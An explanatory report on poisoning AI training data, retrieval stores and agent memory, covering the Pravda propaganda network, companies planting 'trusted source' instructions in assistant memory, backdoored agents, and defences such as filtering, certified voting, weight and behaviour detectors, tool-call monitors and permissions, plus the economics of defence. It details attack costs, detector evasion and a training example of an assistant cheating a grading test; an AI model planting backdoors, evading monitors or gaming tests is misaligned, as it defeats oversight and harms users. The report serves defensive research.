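Pravda is a far larger operation, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. This presumably keeps the cost per article low. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, believes the network is meant to influence chatbots rather than human readers.

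Whether it has done so is disputed. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), an audit of four chatbots, found little evidence that deliberate flooding was the cause. Data voids, the alternative in its title, are subjects on which reliable sources have written very little, so a chatbot searching for them finds little except propaganda. This could happen even if nobody wrote the propaganda to influence chatbots.

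Under either explanation, the propaganda could have arrived through live search. The same is true of the propaganda described in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, July 2026), since a chatbot that cites a page has normally just looked it up. A developer can block a website from search results much more easily than remove its influence from a trained model.

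DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked for the network in training data instead. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects this increase to skew future models, but couldn't test that because the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before most of the articles existed.

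DFRLab could test older propaganda by giving the model the first sentence of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. The model reproduced an article by the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But DFRLab couldn't recover anything from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive had nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Common Crawl missed the text of most articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, because their pages load it through JavaScript, which Common Crawl doesn't run. It saved empty pages, so those articles were lost before any filter could reject them.

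These tests measure memorisation, which is a poor proxy for influence. A model may reproduce an article without treating its claims as true or repeating them in conversation, and it may learn a claim from thousands of differently worded pages without being able to reproduce any of them. The tests do show that a well-staffed operation can accidentally waste much of its output.

At its 2024 pace, Pravda would publish 500,000 articles in about seven weeks, but 75 million would take 21 years. If only the number of articles matters, a network of this size could produce enough text for an agent backdoor, provided that crawlers collected the pages and filters did not remove them. So far, the archive includes only a small part of what the network publishes.

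### Companies that write to an assistant's memory

The attackers in the best-documented case of memory poisoning were ordinary businesses. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes buttons on web pages that offer to summarise the page with an AI assistant. Clicking one opens the assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such requests from 31 companies in web links sent by email. The companies worked in finance, health, law and other fields, and one sold security products.

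This took almost no money or skill, since free tools generate the buttons. The companies needed only a user to click, not access to a model or its training data. Several of the requests concerned health or financial advice, where a biased recommendation could do real harm.

Microsoft documents the attempts much better than their results. It says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its own assistant, Copilot, no longer behaved as people had reported earlier. It gives no figures for how many users clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many later recommendations changed. The case shows that organisations will try to poison memory when it is cheap and looks like marketing. It also weakens the argument that poisoning is unprofitable, at least for agents that recommend products.

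### Why careful attackers are missing

All of these attackers were easy to notice. Pliny publicised the jailbreaks, Pravda publishes millions of articles in the open, and the companies wrote their instructions into links that anyone could read. An attacker who used a narrow trigger and told nobody would be much harder to find.

Experience with ordinary hacking also suggests that counting known poisoning cases would overstate the role of amateurs and marketers and understate that of states. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years.

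Secrecy isn't evidence that hidden attacks exist. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had changed owners and begun serving different pictures. They found one, whose new owner was a domain dealer showing advertisements. But their search could detect only one method of poisoning, in datasets that few agents depend on.

The costs calculated above may also overstate what a state would pay. RAND warns against judging such attackers by the full cost of an operation, because they reuse tools and infrastructure they have already paid for. An attacker starting from nothing would have to build websites, attract crawlers and wait, but a propaganda network with 150 sites and regular visits from Common Crawl could publish poisoned documents among its usual articles for little more than the cost of writing them.

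## How do defences change what an attacker needs?

A defence can force an attacker to place more poison, lower the highest success rate that any amount of poison can reach, or stop the attack entirely. For example, an attack's success rate might level off at 90% once 1,000 poisoned examples are in the training data. If a filter removes nine-tenths of the poison, the attacker has to supply 10,000 examples to get the same result. If a monitor blocks 95% of the agent's malicious commands, the success rate never rises above 4.5%, however many examples the attacker supplies. If the agent has no permission to run such commands, the attack fails regardless of the attacker's skill or resources.

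A filter means the attacker needs more poison to reach the same success rate, while a monitor lowers the highest success rate the attacker can reach. If the agent lacks a permission the attack depends on, adding more poison doesn't help. Few researchers have measured a full dose-response curve (attack success against amount of poison) with and without a defence, so most of the evidence comes from tests at one or two amounts.

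### Filtering and tracking training data

If a filter removes a share *f* of the poison at random, the attacker needs 1/(1 − *f*) times as much. A filter that removed 90% would raise the illustrative $5,000 price of the agent backdoor to $50,000. That is more than the $10,000 RAND's lone professional can spend, but a criminal group with $1 million could pay even if the filter removed 99%.

Real filters remove some kinds of poison more often than others. For example, having a model rewrite web text before training hinders attackers who plant gibberish far more than those who plant claims about a brand.

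Against some kinds of poison, filtering may barely increase the skill or resources an attacker needs. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning, the effect behind the German number lists. Their attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. It survived even when the defender knew exactly how the attacker had placed the poison. They recommend that developers also inspect the model's internals and audit the model after training.

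Provenance records show where each piece of data came from, so they can help even when the content looks harmless. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note, proposes that AI companies keep tamper-proof records of everything that goes into training. An insider or hacker could then no longer add even small amounts of unrecorded data. The records would not stop poisoned data that arrives through an approved source, such as a web crawl, but a company could search the saved data later if an audit of the finished model found something odd.

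### Guarantees from a majority vote

A certified defence comes with a proof that a particular output will stay the same if fewer than a stated number of items are poisoned. For training data, the usual method is to divide the dataset into separate parts, train one model on each part and let the models vote. Each example goes to only one model, so one poisoned example can change at most one vote.

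Suppose 500 models vote on an agent's next action, and 400 choose to open an invoice, 80 to pay it and 20 to do something else. Each vote the attacker moves from "open" to "pay" narrows the 320-vote gap by two. With 159 poisoned examples, the result is at worst 241 to 239, and the agent still opens the invoice. With 160, it could be a tie. In general, the leading choice is safe from *k* poisoned examples if its lead is at least 2*k* + 1 votes.

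In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied this method to agents. They divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts of 100 each and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small open model on each part. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change which tool the agent called. With 500 models voting, the guarantee cannot exceed about 250 examples, so the models must have been nearly unanimous on at least half of the requests.

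A guarantee of that size would cover the 100 poisoned examples that backdoored Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agent, but not the 454 they used on their web-browsing agent, whose dataset was almost as large as this one. An attack that goes over the limit may still fail, because the proof assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of a model, and no real attack comes close to that.

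Voting may protect against more poison than its guarantee covers. Ghitu and Wicker also tested an attack that poisoned 10% of the data on people's preferences between answers, to make the model favour a chosen subject such as a company. A vote among 20 models has no guarantee against that much poison, but in the worst case for a single model, it cut the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. This may be because an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset. Dividing a dataset among 20 models leaves the poison rate in each part about the same, but each model sees only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, which may be too few to learn from.

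### What the guarantee costs and leaves out

In the tool-use test, the vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model without fine-tuning. A fairer comparison would be one model trained on all 50,000 examples, which would probably do better than 500 models that each saw 100. The guarantee means only that poison couldn't have changed the vote, so it also applies to wrong choices. On a single chip, each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, although a company could recover the speed by running the models in parallel on many chips. A version that trained only the last three layers was about six times as fast, but its accuracy fell to 54% and its median guarantee to 163 examples.

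Splitting the training data into fewer, larger parts would give each model more to learn from. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) found that using few parts can give stronger guarantees than using very many, if one calculates more precisely how poison affects each model. That result covers only attackers who change the labels on examples, and it relies on models that are already fairly robust.

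Guarantees also weaken quickly as the output gets longer. A language model chooses each token based on the earlier ones, so changing one token can change everything after it. In the preference experiment, with the model OLMo-1B, the best of three voting methods guaranteed that an average of about eight tokens would stay unchanged against one poisoned example, and less than one token against nine. Guarantees against one specific harmful text covered more tokens, about nine against nine poisoned examples, but a command that downloads and runs a script can easily be longer.

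An agent's task may involve dozens of such outputs. If each step independently had a 95% chance of being covered by a guarantee, only about 60% of ten-step tasks would be covered at every step (0.95¹⁰). Ghitu and Wicker get much stronger results for conversations by counting an attack as successful only if it lasts for several turns. That makes sense for bad advice, which a user may question, but an agent can do the damage in one turn by sending money to the wrong account. They also leave backdoors with triggers as an open problem. Each guarantee covers only one request, so a strong result on an ordinary request doesn't apply to the same request with a trigger added.

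### Voting on retrieved documents

The same idea works on a retrieval store. The agent answers separately from each document it retrieves, then takes the majority answer. If it retrieves five documents, an attacker needs to poison three of them, whereas without the vote the chance of success rises with the first planted document. Solanki and colleagues point out that this approach relies on clean passages outnumbering malicious ones. The attack by Zou and colleagues filled all five places, so a simple vote would not have stopped it.

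*PRA-RAG* (2026) describes a more elaborate method that looks for an answer that most combinations of the retrieved texts support. In one test against the same attack, the model gave the attacker's answer to 1% of questions and the correct answer to 62%. However, its comparisons with other defences used a poison rate of 20%, so most of the retrieved texts were probably clean.

The way a defence counts votes also affects whether an attack succeeds. *SMSR* (2026) tested a defence for agent memory that runs the agent several times, leaving out different parts of its memory each time. When the defence compared the exact wording of the answers, one planted memory succeeded in 93.3% of tests. Most clean runs produced some version of "I don't know", but the wording differed, so each answer got only one vote. The poisoned runs all produced the same false claim, so their votes were counted together.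 Comparing the meaning of the answers instead cut the success rate to 13.3% on the same runs. Over 30 repetitions the rate was 37.8%, still an improvement but a much smaller one than in the first 15 tests.

### Clean training after the poison

Further training on clean data nearly eliminated one backdoor in Llama but had little effect on the backdoors in Boisvert and colleagues' heavily poisoned agents. An attacker with enough poisoned data may therefore be able to make a backdoor survive clean training, but no one has tested this by varying the amount of poisoned data while keeping the clean training the same.

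Clean examples work much better if they contain the trigger, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't write such examples. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) studied models trained to show an unwanted behaviour under one particular prompt, which then acts like a trigger. Replacing 5% to 50% of the mixed responses under that prompt with clean ones weakened the behaviour in every setup.

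Some defences try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review, concludes that ordinary safety training does not dependably clean a model, but that targeted latent adversarial training removed backdoors better without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to resist. Another method, so far only a proposal from Forethought, is for developers to plant ten passwords of their own, train the model to ignore them, and see whether it also stops responding to the attacker's.

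### Inspecting a published model

Someone who downloads a model usually knows only its benchmark scores, which don't reveal a backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues tested their backdoored agents on 18 standard benchmarks. The average scores of the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models ranged from 0.1 points below the original model's to 0.6 points above it. Four tests of safety and factual accuracy also failed to reliably distinguish poisoned models from a clean model with the same fine-tuning. Benchmarks measure average behaviour, and none of their questions contained the trigger.

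Two other checks did find the backdoor. One gave the model ordinary requests, without the trigger, at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely outputs more common. At the highest temperature, the poisoned models issued the malicious command on 2% to 4% of these requests, while the clean model never did in 12,000 trials. This check needs only the model's weights and a way to recognise a malicious command, but the researchers searched for the exact command they had planted, which a real inspector wouldn't know.

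The other check measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights. At 4 billion parameters, the largest shift in the poisoned model was 2.2 times the largest in the clean one, and at 8 billion it was about 1.5 times. An inspector has to train a clean model by the same recipe for comparison, so the check suits sites that host models better than their users.

Lelle compared a behavioural detector with a weight detector in more detail, using poisoned adapters for a classifier that screens prompts for attacks. The behavioural detector puts each of about 20 phrases in front of known attacks and records how often each phrase gets them past the classifier. It flags an adapter if one phrase succeeds far more often than average, or if the average success rate is high. The weight detector measures how unevenly training changed the adapter's 196 components, without running the model.

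| Detector | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | Flagged 30 of 30 poisoned adapters and 0 of 4 clean ones | Flagged 6 of 6 poisoned adapters and 0 of 1 clean ones, with the same cut-off |
| Weights | Flagged 30 of 30 poisoned adapters and 0 of 4 clean ones | Could flag at most 9 of 19 poisoned adapters without flagging any of 4 clean ones |

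The weight detector did not transfer to the larger model. Its AUC, the chance that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, fell from 1.000 to about 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. In the larger model, the random starting values changed the measurements more than the poison did. The same problem could also affect the weight comparison by Pallakonda and colleagues, which did not include a range of clean models to show how much they normally differ from each other.

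The behavioural detector transferred without retuning, including to a Llama model. However, each of these tests included only one clean adapter, so the detector's false-positive rate is unknown. It did best when some of its phrases resembled the trigger. Without such phrases, it caught 25 or 26 of the 30 poisoned adapters in the smaller model, depending on the statistic used.

Other methods try to find the trigger. A Microsoft scanner described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed malicious output and flagged none of 13 clean ones. If every model were scanned and the detection rate held, about one in eight backdoored models would get through. The scan would therefore lower the attacker's maximum success rate, but it would not change how much poison a backdoor requires.

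Khilar (2026) compared a suspect model's weights with those of its base model and several clean fine-tunes in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the comparison ranked a piece of the real trigger first among tens of thousands of tokens. Finding the trigger didn't show where to remove the backdoor, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values.

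Knowledge of the defence made a large difference. Khilar also built attackers who knew how the method worked, and two of them reduced its success to zero, in some versions without weakening the backdoor. Access may matter even more. Khilar reviews mathematical proofs that an attacker can hide a backdoor in certain networks so well that no efficient inspection would find it. In those proofs, the attacker constructs the weights directly. An attacker who can only supply training data depends on ordinary training to install the backdoor, and according to one theoretical argument, an inspector can recover anything a model can learn this way.

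### How stealth limits the attacker

Adding more poisoned examples makes a backdoor more reliable, but can also make it easier to notice. Pallakonda and colleagues' backdoors often fired without the trigger once poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. An attacker who builds the whole dataset therefore needs to include enough poison for the backdoor to work, but not so much that it fires without the trigger.

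Lelle's results suggest a similar limit. When the detector had no phrases resembling the trigger, every poisoned adapter it missed had been trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples. At those counts, the attack worked on 31% to 56% of test prompts on average. The detector caught every adapter trained on 20 or more, where average success was 69% or higher. A check like this reduces what an attacker can achieve undetected, though it doesn't stop the model from learning the backdoor.

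Testing poison on its own can also make it look weaker than it is, because some poison works only when mixed with similar clean data. Clarke and colleagues found this with the number lists and bird names, and also with examples in which an assistant cheats on a grading test under a prompt that tells it to care only about passing. Qwen3-8B trained only on the cheating examples gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate was 15.7% when the cheating examples made up a fifth of a dataset of the same size and the rest were honest answers to similar tasks.

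The effect depended on which clean data filled the other four-fifths. The rate was 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with mathematics problems. A developer who wants to test a suspicious batch therefore has to mix it with the data it will join. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify where data came from, such as distinctive templates, before combining sources, because these features can become triggers. When they removed the trigger names from their number lists, the backdoor disappeared in all nine settings they tried. But they already knew what to remove, and they haven't tested the general precaution.

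### Checks on what enters memory

A filter on memory has to be much stricter than a filter on training data, because the attacker may need only one note to get through. If a filter stops 90% of malicious notes and an attacker makes ten independent attempts, at least one gets through 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Against a training attack that requires 1,000 examples, the same filter would make the attacker supply about 10,000.

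Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested their hospital agent with a filter that gives each candidate memory a trust score from 0 to 1. The score combines rules about suspicious wording, checks on the agent's code and a language model's judgement. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, both poisoned and harmless, which left the agent without a memory.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the filter accepted 82 of 151 candidate memories, and 54 of those were malicious. Every accepted memory had a perfect score, so a second filter that ignored low-scoring memories at retrieval would have removed none of them. The filter used the model's confidence as a measure of safety, but the model also assigned high confidence to the malicious memories. The six ordinary memories in the same researchers' other test were a better defence.

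A filter can do better in a store with a regular structure. Solanki and colleagues' military rules fall into three categories, and their filter removes rules whose wording doesn't clearly belong to any one of them. It kept every poisoned rule out of the model's prompt at poison rates from 1.6% to 25%, and added only 7 milliseconds per mission. But the researchers used one method to write all the poisoned rules, and designed the filter around a feature that method produces. The result therefore shows only that the filter works on that kind of poison in a store of 60 clean rules.

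### Checking and limiting actions

Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that examines each tool call before it runs, because a poisoned agent has to act before it can do harm, whatever route the poison took. A small classifier screens each call in about 4 milliseconds and sends the most suspicious ones to a language model, which uses the conversation to assess whether the user's request justifies the call. The monitor doesn't need access to the agent's weights or training data.

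Across 10,007 tool calls, the monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. The classifier alone also caught every malicious call but wrongly flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. Adding the language model brought the average delay to about half a second per call. Even with the full monitor, an agent that made 200 legitimate calls a day would trigger three or four false alarms daily. If one call in 10,000 were malicious, there would be about 173 false alarms for each real attack.

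The perfect detection rate is limited evidence, because the more than 3,000 malicious calls in the test all used the same command in different conversations. If the commands had all been different, catching every one would mean that the monitor probably misses fewer than one in 1,000. But a monitor that misses half of all possible payloads would have an even chance of being able to detect this one, and if it could, it would catch it nearly every time. The storage address in the command also contained an abbreviation of "exfiltration", meaning data theft, which may have made the command easier to recognise. The researchers say that the test measures how consistently the monitor catches one payload, and they give no margin of error for that reason. The false-positive rate is more informative, because the legitimate calls included thousands of different commands.

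A developer with access to the agent's internals can also monitor them for signs of a backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity could identify when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Those were controlled experiments, and any monitor that relies on a trained model can itself be poisoned, as happened with the security filter that Lelle backdoored.

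Permissions can block a harmful action even when nobody recognises the attack. In the earlier example, 54 of the 1,000 agents that received a false notice about a supplier's bank details paid the wrong account. If the agents could pay only accounts that a person had already confirmed with the supplier, none of those payments would go through, and sending more notices or writing more persuasive ones wouldn't help. The attacker would have to deceive the person instead, or choose a payload that the rules allow. For example, an agent that may recommend suppliers but not pay them can still recommend the wrong one. Permissions stop more or better poison from increasing the attacker's success at the specific actions they restrict, but the amount and quality of the poison still matter for everything else.

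### Testing defences against stronger attackers

Most of these defences were tested against only one attack each, built by researchers who weren't trying hard to beat them. Forethought proposes a contest between an attacking team and a defending team, in which the attackers get steadily more resources.

1. The defenders set up the best available data filters and audits, then stop changing them.
2. The attackers try to train a model that passes the audits and still misbehaves in use. If they fail, they gain the ability to insert large amounts of poison at any point in training.
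3. If that isn't enough, they may test their poison repeatedly against the defenders' methods, and after that they may examine the model's internals partway through training.
4. Once an attack works, the attackers stop changing it and the defenders look for an answer.
5. If the defenders find one, the contest starts again. If they can't, they get extra security measures, such as keeping their audit methods secret, until they win reliably.

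This would show what an attacker needs to beat a defence, which a single detection rate can't show. It could also show which precautions are worth taking. For example, if attackers succeed only when they can practise against the audits, a company has a strong reason to keep the audits secret.

Forethought would also study three levels of defence. In its Plan A, companies record all training data, audit finished models and prevent anyone from swapping a deployed model for another. Plan B drops the data records, which puts attackers in a much stronger position. Plan C also drops the protection against swapping, so an attacker could replace the model instead of poisoning it. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that leading companies were in the Plan C situation. It would put about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C.

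The attackers in the contest keep each advantage when they receive the next, so if they first succeed after gaining access to the model's internals, the result won't show whether they also needed the large amount of poison or the practice. Testing this would require further rounds in which they have each advantage alone. Each attack in those rounds would also need several training runs, since identical data can produce a backdoor in one run but not another.

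## Where should defenders spend first?

Few defenders can afford every defence at full strength, so most have to decide how much a partial defence is worth. The value of a partial filter depends on the shape of the dose-response curve and on how much poison the attacker can place.

### Three attackers and three filters

Suppose three attackers can place 100, 1,000 and 100,000 poisoned items in a developer's training data, and the developer can choose a filter that removes 90%, 99% or 99.9% of them. On a threshold curve, the attack always works if at least 750 items survive and never works otherwise. On a gradual curve, the success rate is log₁₀(surviving items) ÷ 5, with a floor of zero, so each tenfold increase in surviving items adds 20 percentage points. The 750 is the lowest count at which Pallakonda and colleagues saw a working backdoor, but all the other numbers here are invented, including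 the success rates in the table.

| Poison removed | Threshold: 100 placed | Threshold: 1,000 placed | Threshold: 100,000 placed | Gradual: 100 placed | Gradual: 1,000 placed | Gradual: 100,000 placed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 99% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |

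On the threshold curve, the 90% filter stops the middle attacker, the 99% filter adds no further protection, and the 99.9% filter stops the strongest attacker. On the gradual curve, each upgrade lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points for every attacker who can still succeed, but the strongest attacker still succeeds 40% of the time against the best filter.

On the threshold curve, a developer who upgrades one step at a time and stops when a step brings no benefit would never reach the 99.9% filter. Removing just over 25% of the poison is enough to stop the middle attacker, but stopping the strongest takes just over 99.25%. A developer who knew this would buy a filter that just meets one of those two requirements, because anything in between stops no additional attacker.

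In practice, developers don't know how much poison an attacker can place. Suppose the threshold is still 750 items, but the attacker's supply could be anywhere from 100 to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. The attack then has a 71% chance of working without a filter, 38% with the 90% filter, 4% with the 99% filter and none with the 99.9% filter. Upgrading from the 90% to the 99% filter made no difference against the three known attackers, but here it lowers the attack's chance of success by 33 percentage points. When a developer is unsure about the attacker's supply, better filters reduce the risk more gradually, even though the attack has a fixed threshold.

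The threshold can also be lower than the developer measures. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) warns that researchers often test defences against randomly chosen poison, which can make a system look much safer than it is. Selecting more effective poison for one small benchmark took about 76 GPU-hours, or roughly $230 at $3 an hour. A developer who measures a threshold of 750 with randomly chosen poison should therefore plan for a lower one.

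### How much is a defence worth?

Economists often start from a model that Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built for ordinary computer security. A firm chooses how much to spend, *z*, to get the largest value of

net benefit = (*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)) × *L* − *z*

Here *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds without extra spending, and *S*(*z*, *v*) is the chance that remains after spending *z*. *L* is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

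In their model, Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar spent reduces the attacker's chance of success, but by less than the dollar before. They also assume a single threat, a fixed chance of attack, no fixed costs and a firm that cares only about average outcomes. They exclude catastrophic losses, for which that last assumption would be unrealistic.

For example, suppose a successful attack would lose the defender $400,000 (*L*), the attack has a 50% chance of success without extra spending (*v*), and spending *z* dollars lowers that chance to *v* ÷ (1 + *z*/100,000). The expected loss without extra spending is $200,000. The best amount to spend is about $41,000, which lowers the attacker's chance to 35%. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two families of curves relating spending to the chance of success, the best amount is always below 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss without extra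 spending.

They also found that the most exposed data isn't always the best place to spend. In one example, investment pays only if the vulnerability *v* is between about 10% and 70%, because data above that range costs too much to protect. This might be true of open web text, since a developer can't control who publishes it.

According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later article on the model, mathematicians extended the 37% limit to many other curves, but the limit doesn't always hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed curves that meet all the original assumptions and justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Dropping a smoothness condition raised this to nearly 100%.

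A threshold contradicts the model more directly, because the model assumes diminishing returns. Suppose the attacker with 100,000 items is certain to attack, the attack would cost the developer $300,000, and each tenfold improvement in the filter costs $100,000. On the threshold curve, spending up to about $212,000 has no effect, but spending slightly more stops the attack. A developer who considered only the return on the first dollar would spend nothing, but spending about $213,000 to avoid the loss is worthwhile, even though it is 71% of the loss.

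On the gradual curve, each $100,000 would prevent only $60,000 of expected losses, so the developer should buy no filter. If the loss were $510,000, each $100,000 would prevent $102,000, so spending $500,000 would be worthwhile. Diminishing returns may still be realistic when the attacker's supply is uncertain or each improvement in the filter costs more than the last. But the 37% limit is a poor budgeting rule for poisoning unless the developer has some evidence about the curve.

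### When the attacker responds

*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) models an attacker who sees the defence before deciding how many attempts to make. In one of its examples, scaled to millions of dollars, a successful attack gains the attacker $10 million and costs the defender the same. Each attempt costs the attacker $1 million and has a 75% chance of success if the defender spends nothing. If the defender spends *z* million dollars, that chance falls to 75% ÷ (1 + *z*).

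At first, more spending on defence makes the attacker try harder. The attacker's optimal effort rises from the equivalent of 1.9 attempts to 3.7 as defence spending reaches about $2.2 million, then falls to zero at $6.9 million. By then an attempt has less than a 10% chance of gaining $10 million, so it no longer pays. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach this point the price of deterrence.

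For the same numbers and a single attempt, the Gordon–Loeb formula gives an optimal budget of only $1.7 million. With that budget, an attacker who can try repeatedly would still succeed 69% of the time, and the defender's spending and expected losses would total about $8.6 million, compared with $6.9 million for full deterrence. In other cases the best choice is to spend nothing or to accept some attacks, and a small change in the system's initial vulnerability can change which choice is best. The assumption of independent attempts fits an attacker who keeps emailing an agent better than one who poisons a single training run.

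Defenders can also deter attackers by repairing damage faster. In Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, the attacker and defender race to find a weakness, and an attacker who wins benefits until the defender repairs it. The attacker gives up if

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (attacker's gain per unit of time × search speed) ÷ cost of searching

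Doubling the speed of repair therefore halves the rate of discovery needed for deterrence. If the product on the left is only a quarter of what deterrence requires, the attacker still succeeds half the time. The defender's best choice may be no extra spending, a partial defence or full deterrence, depending on the price of discovery.

This favours investing in repair for retrieval stores and memory, where a defender can delete a poisoned note as soon as someone finds it. Repairing a backdoored model may mean retraining it and replacing every copy. However, Majumdar and Chavan measure losses by how long a weakness stays open. That measure doesn't suit an agent that sends all the money in a single payment.

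### The cheapest open route

An attacker who meets a good filter may go around it. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) describes a similar shift after British banks began requiring a PIN for card payments. Fraud in shops fell, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card present. The banks had expected some of this, but not how quickly it would happen.

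The same thing can happen with poisoning. Suppose a criminal wants a company's agent to pay the wrong account, and the invented costs of a successful attack are:

- $200 by sending emails that the agent saves to memory
- $5,000 by publishing a poisoned model that the company downloads
- $20,000 by bribing someone at a supplier
- $50,000 by poisoning web text

The attack costs $200 because the criminal will choose email, the cheapest route. That cost wouldn't change if developers made web text a hundred times harder to poison. Blocking a route raises the cost only to that of the next cheapest one, so blocking email would raise it to $5,000, and blocking the poisoned model as well would raise it to $20,000.

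Two attack routes are substitutes only if both serve the attacker's goal and the attacker can use either one. A state that wants a hidden behaviour in millions of copies of a coding agent gains little from emailing one company, and an outsider may have no supplier to bribe. A defender therefore has to work out the cheapest route for each kind of attacker and goal, rather than a single cost for poisoning in general.

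Defenders are also often wrong about which route is cheapest for an attacker. Böhme and Moore simulated a defender facing 25 possible attacks, the cheapest expected to cost the attacker $15,000 and each of the others $1,000 more than the last. A successful attack cost the defender $25,000. A defender who knew the attacker's costs exactly did best to block the 11 cheapest attacks, after which none of the rest was profitable. A defender who was very uncertain about those costs and had to choose every defence at the start did best to buy none, and suffered an attack in every round. An equally uncertain defender who could add defences later bought seven at the start and suffered attacks in about 16% of rounds.

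Waiting to see where attackers strike can therefore be sensible, but only if the defender notices the attacks. Banks can see fraudulent payments in their accounts, and a company can learn from finding a false supplier in its agent's memory, but a developer may never discover a hidden backdoor. Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's own losses, so a choice that is rational for one company may leave its customers badly protected.

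### Securing and recording the data

Forethought makes the case for complete, tamper-proof records of training data. It expects audits without such records (its Plan B) to prove insufficient eventually.

Forethought still gives Plan B the largest share of research effort for now, because companies may not have built the records in time if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. If it takes longer, AI may help build them. These priorities are for research on hidden loyalties that could help someone seize power. Forethought thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. The priorities are not a budget for a business facing a different problem, such as false invoices.

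Banerjee and Aarne calculate how accurate a filter would have to be if records don't stop the poison. They assume that a model is trained on 100 trillion tokens and that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens are enough for a backdoor, as in the gibberish experiment. A filter that removed 99.9% of poison would force an attacker to supply about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the dataset. They conclude that even extremely accurate filters would let through enough poison for a backdoor.

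The filter is stronger than the small percentage makes it look, because it would multiply the number of documents the attacker needs by a thousand, from 250 to 250,000. If a working command needed as many as 500,000 surviving documents, the attacker would need 500 million, which would cost $5 million at one cent each. However, if the filter wrongly rejected even 0.1% of clean text, it would discard 100 billion tokens.

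Filters may also fail to recognise the poison. The attack by Draganov and colleagues hides a preference for a person, country or religion in short, ordinary answers. A classifier trained on known samples could assign an answer to the correct one of five groups only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, their main datasets consisted entirely of poison, so even if a filter removed half of the samples, the rest would still be 100% poisoned.

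That matters because the attack's success in their tests depended on the poison rate. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. A developer could therefore gain some protection against this kind of poison by limiting the share of training data from any one supplier. Against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, a smaller share would help only if it also reduced the number of poisoned examples.

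### Auditing the finished model

An audit can catch poison that entered by any route, including one the company didn't know about. Draganov and colleagues recommend audits, but when they tried them on their own attack, the audits detected it only some of the time and did worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think tests of a model's behaviour are unlikely to find a backdoor, and want companies to also examine the model's internal workings at every saved stage of training.

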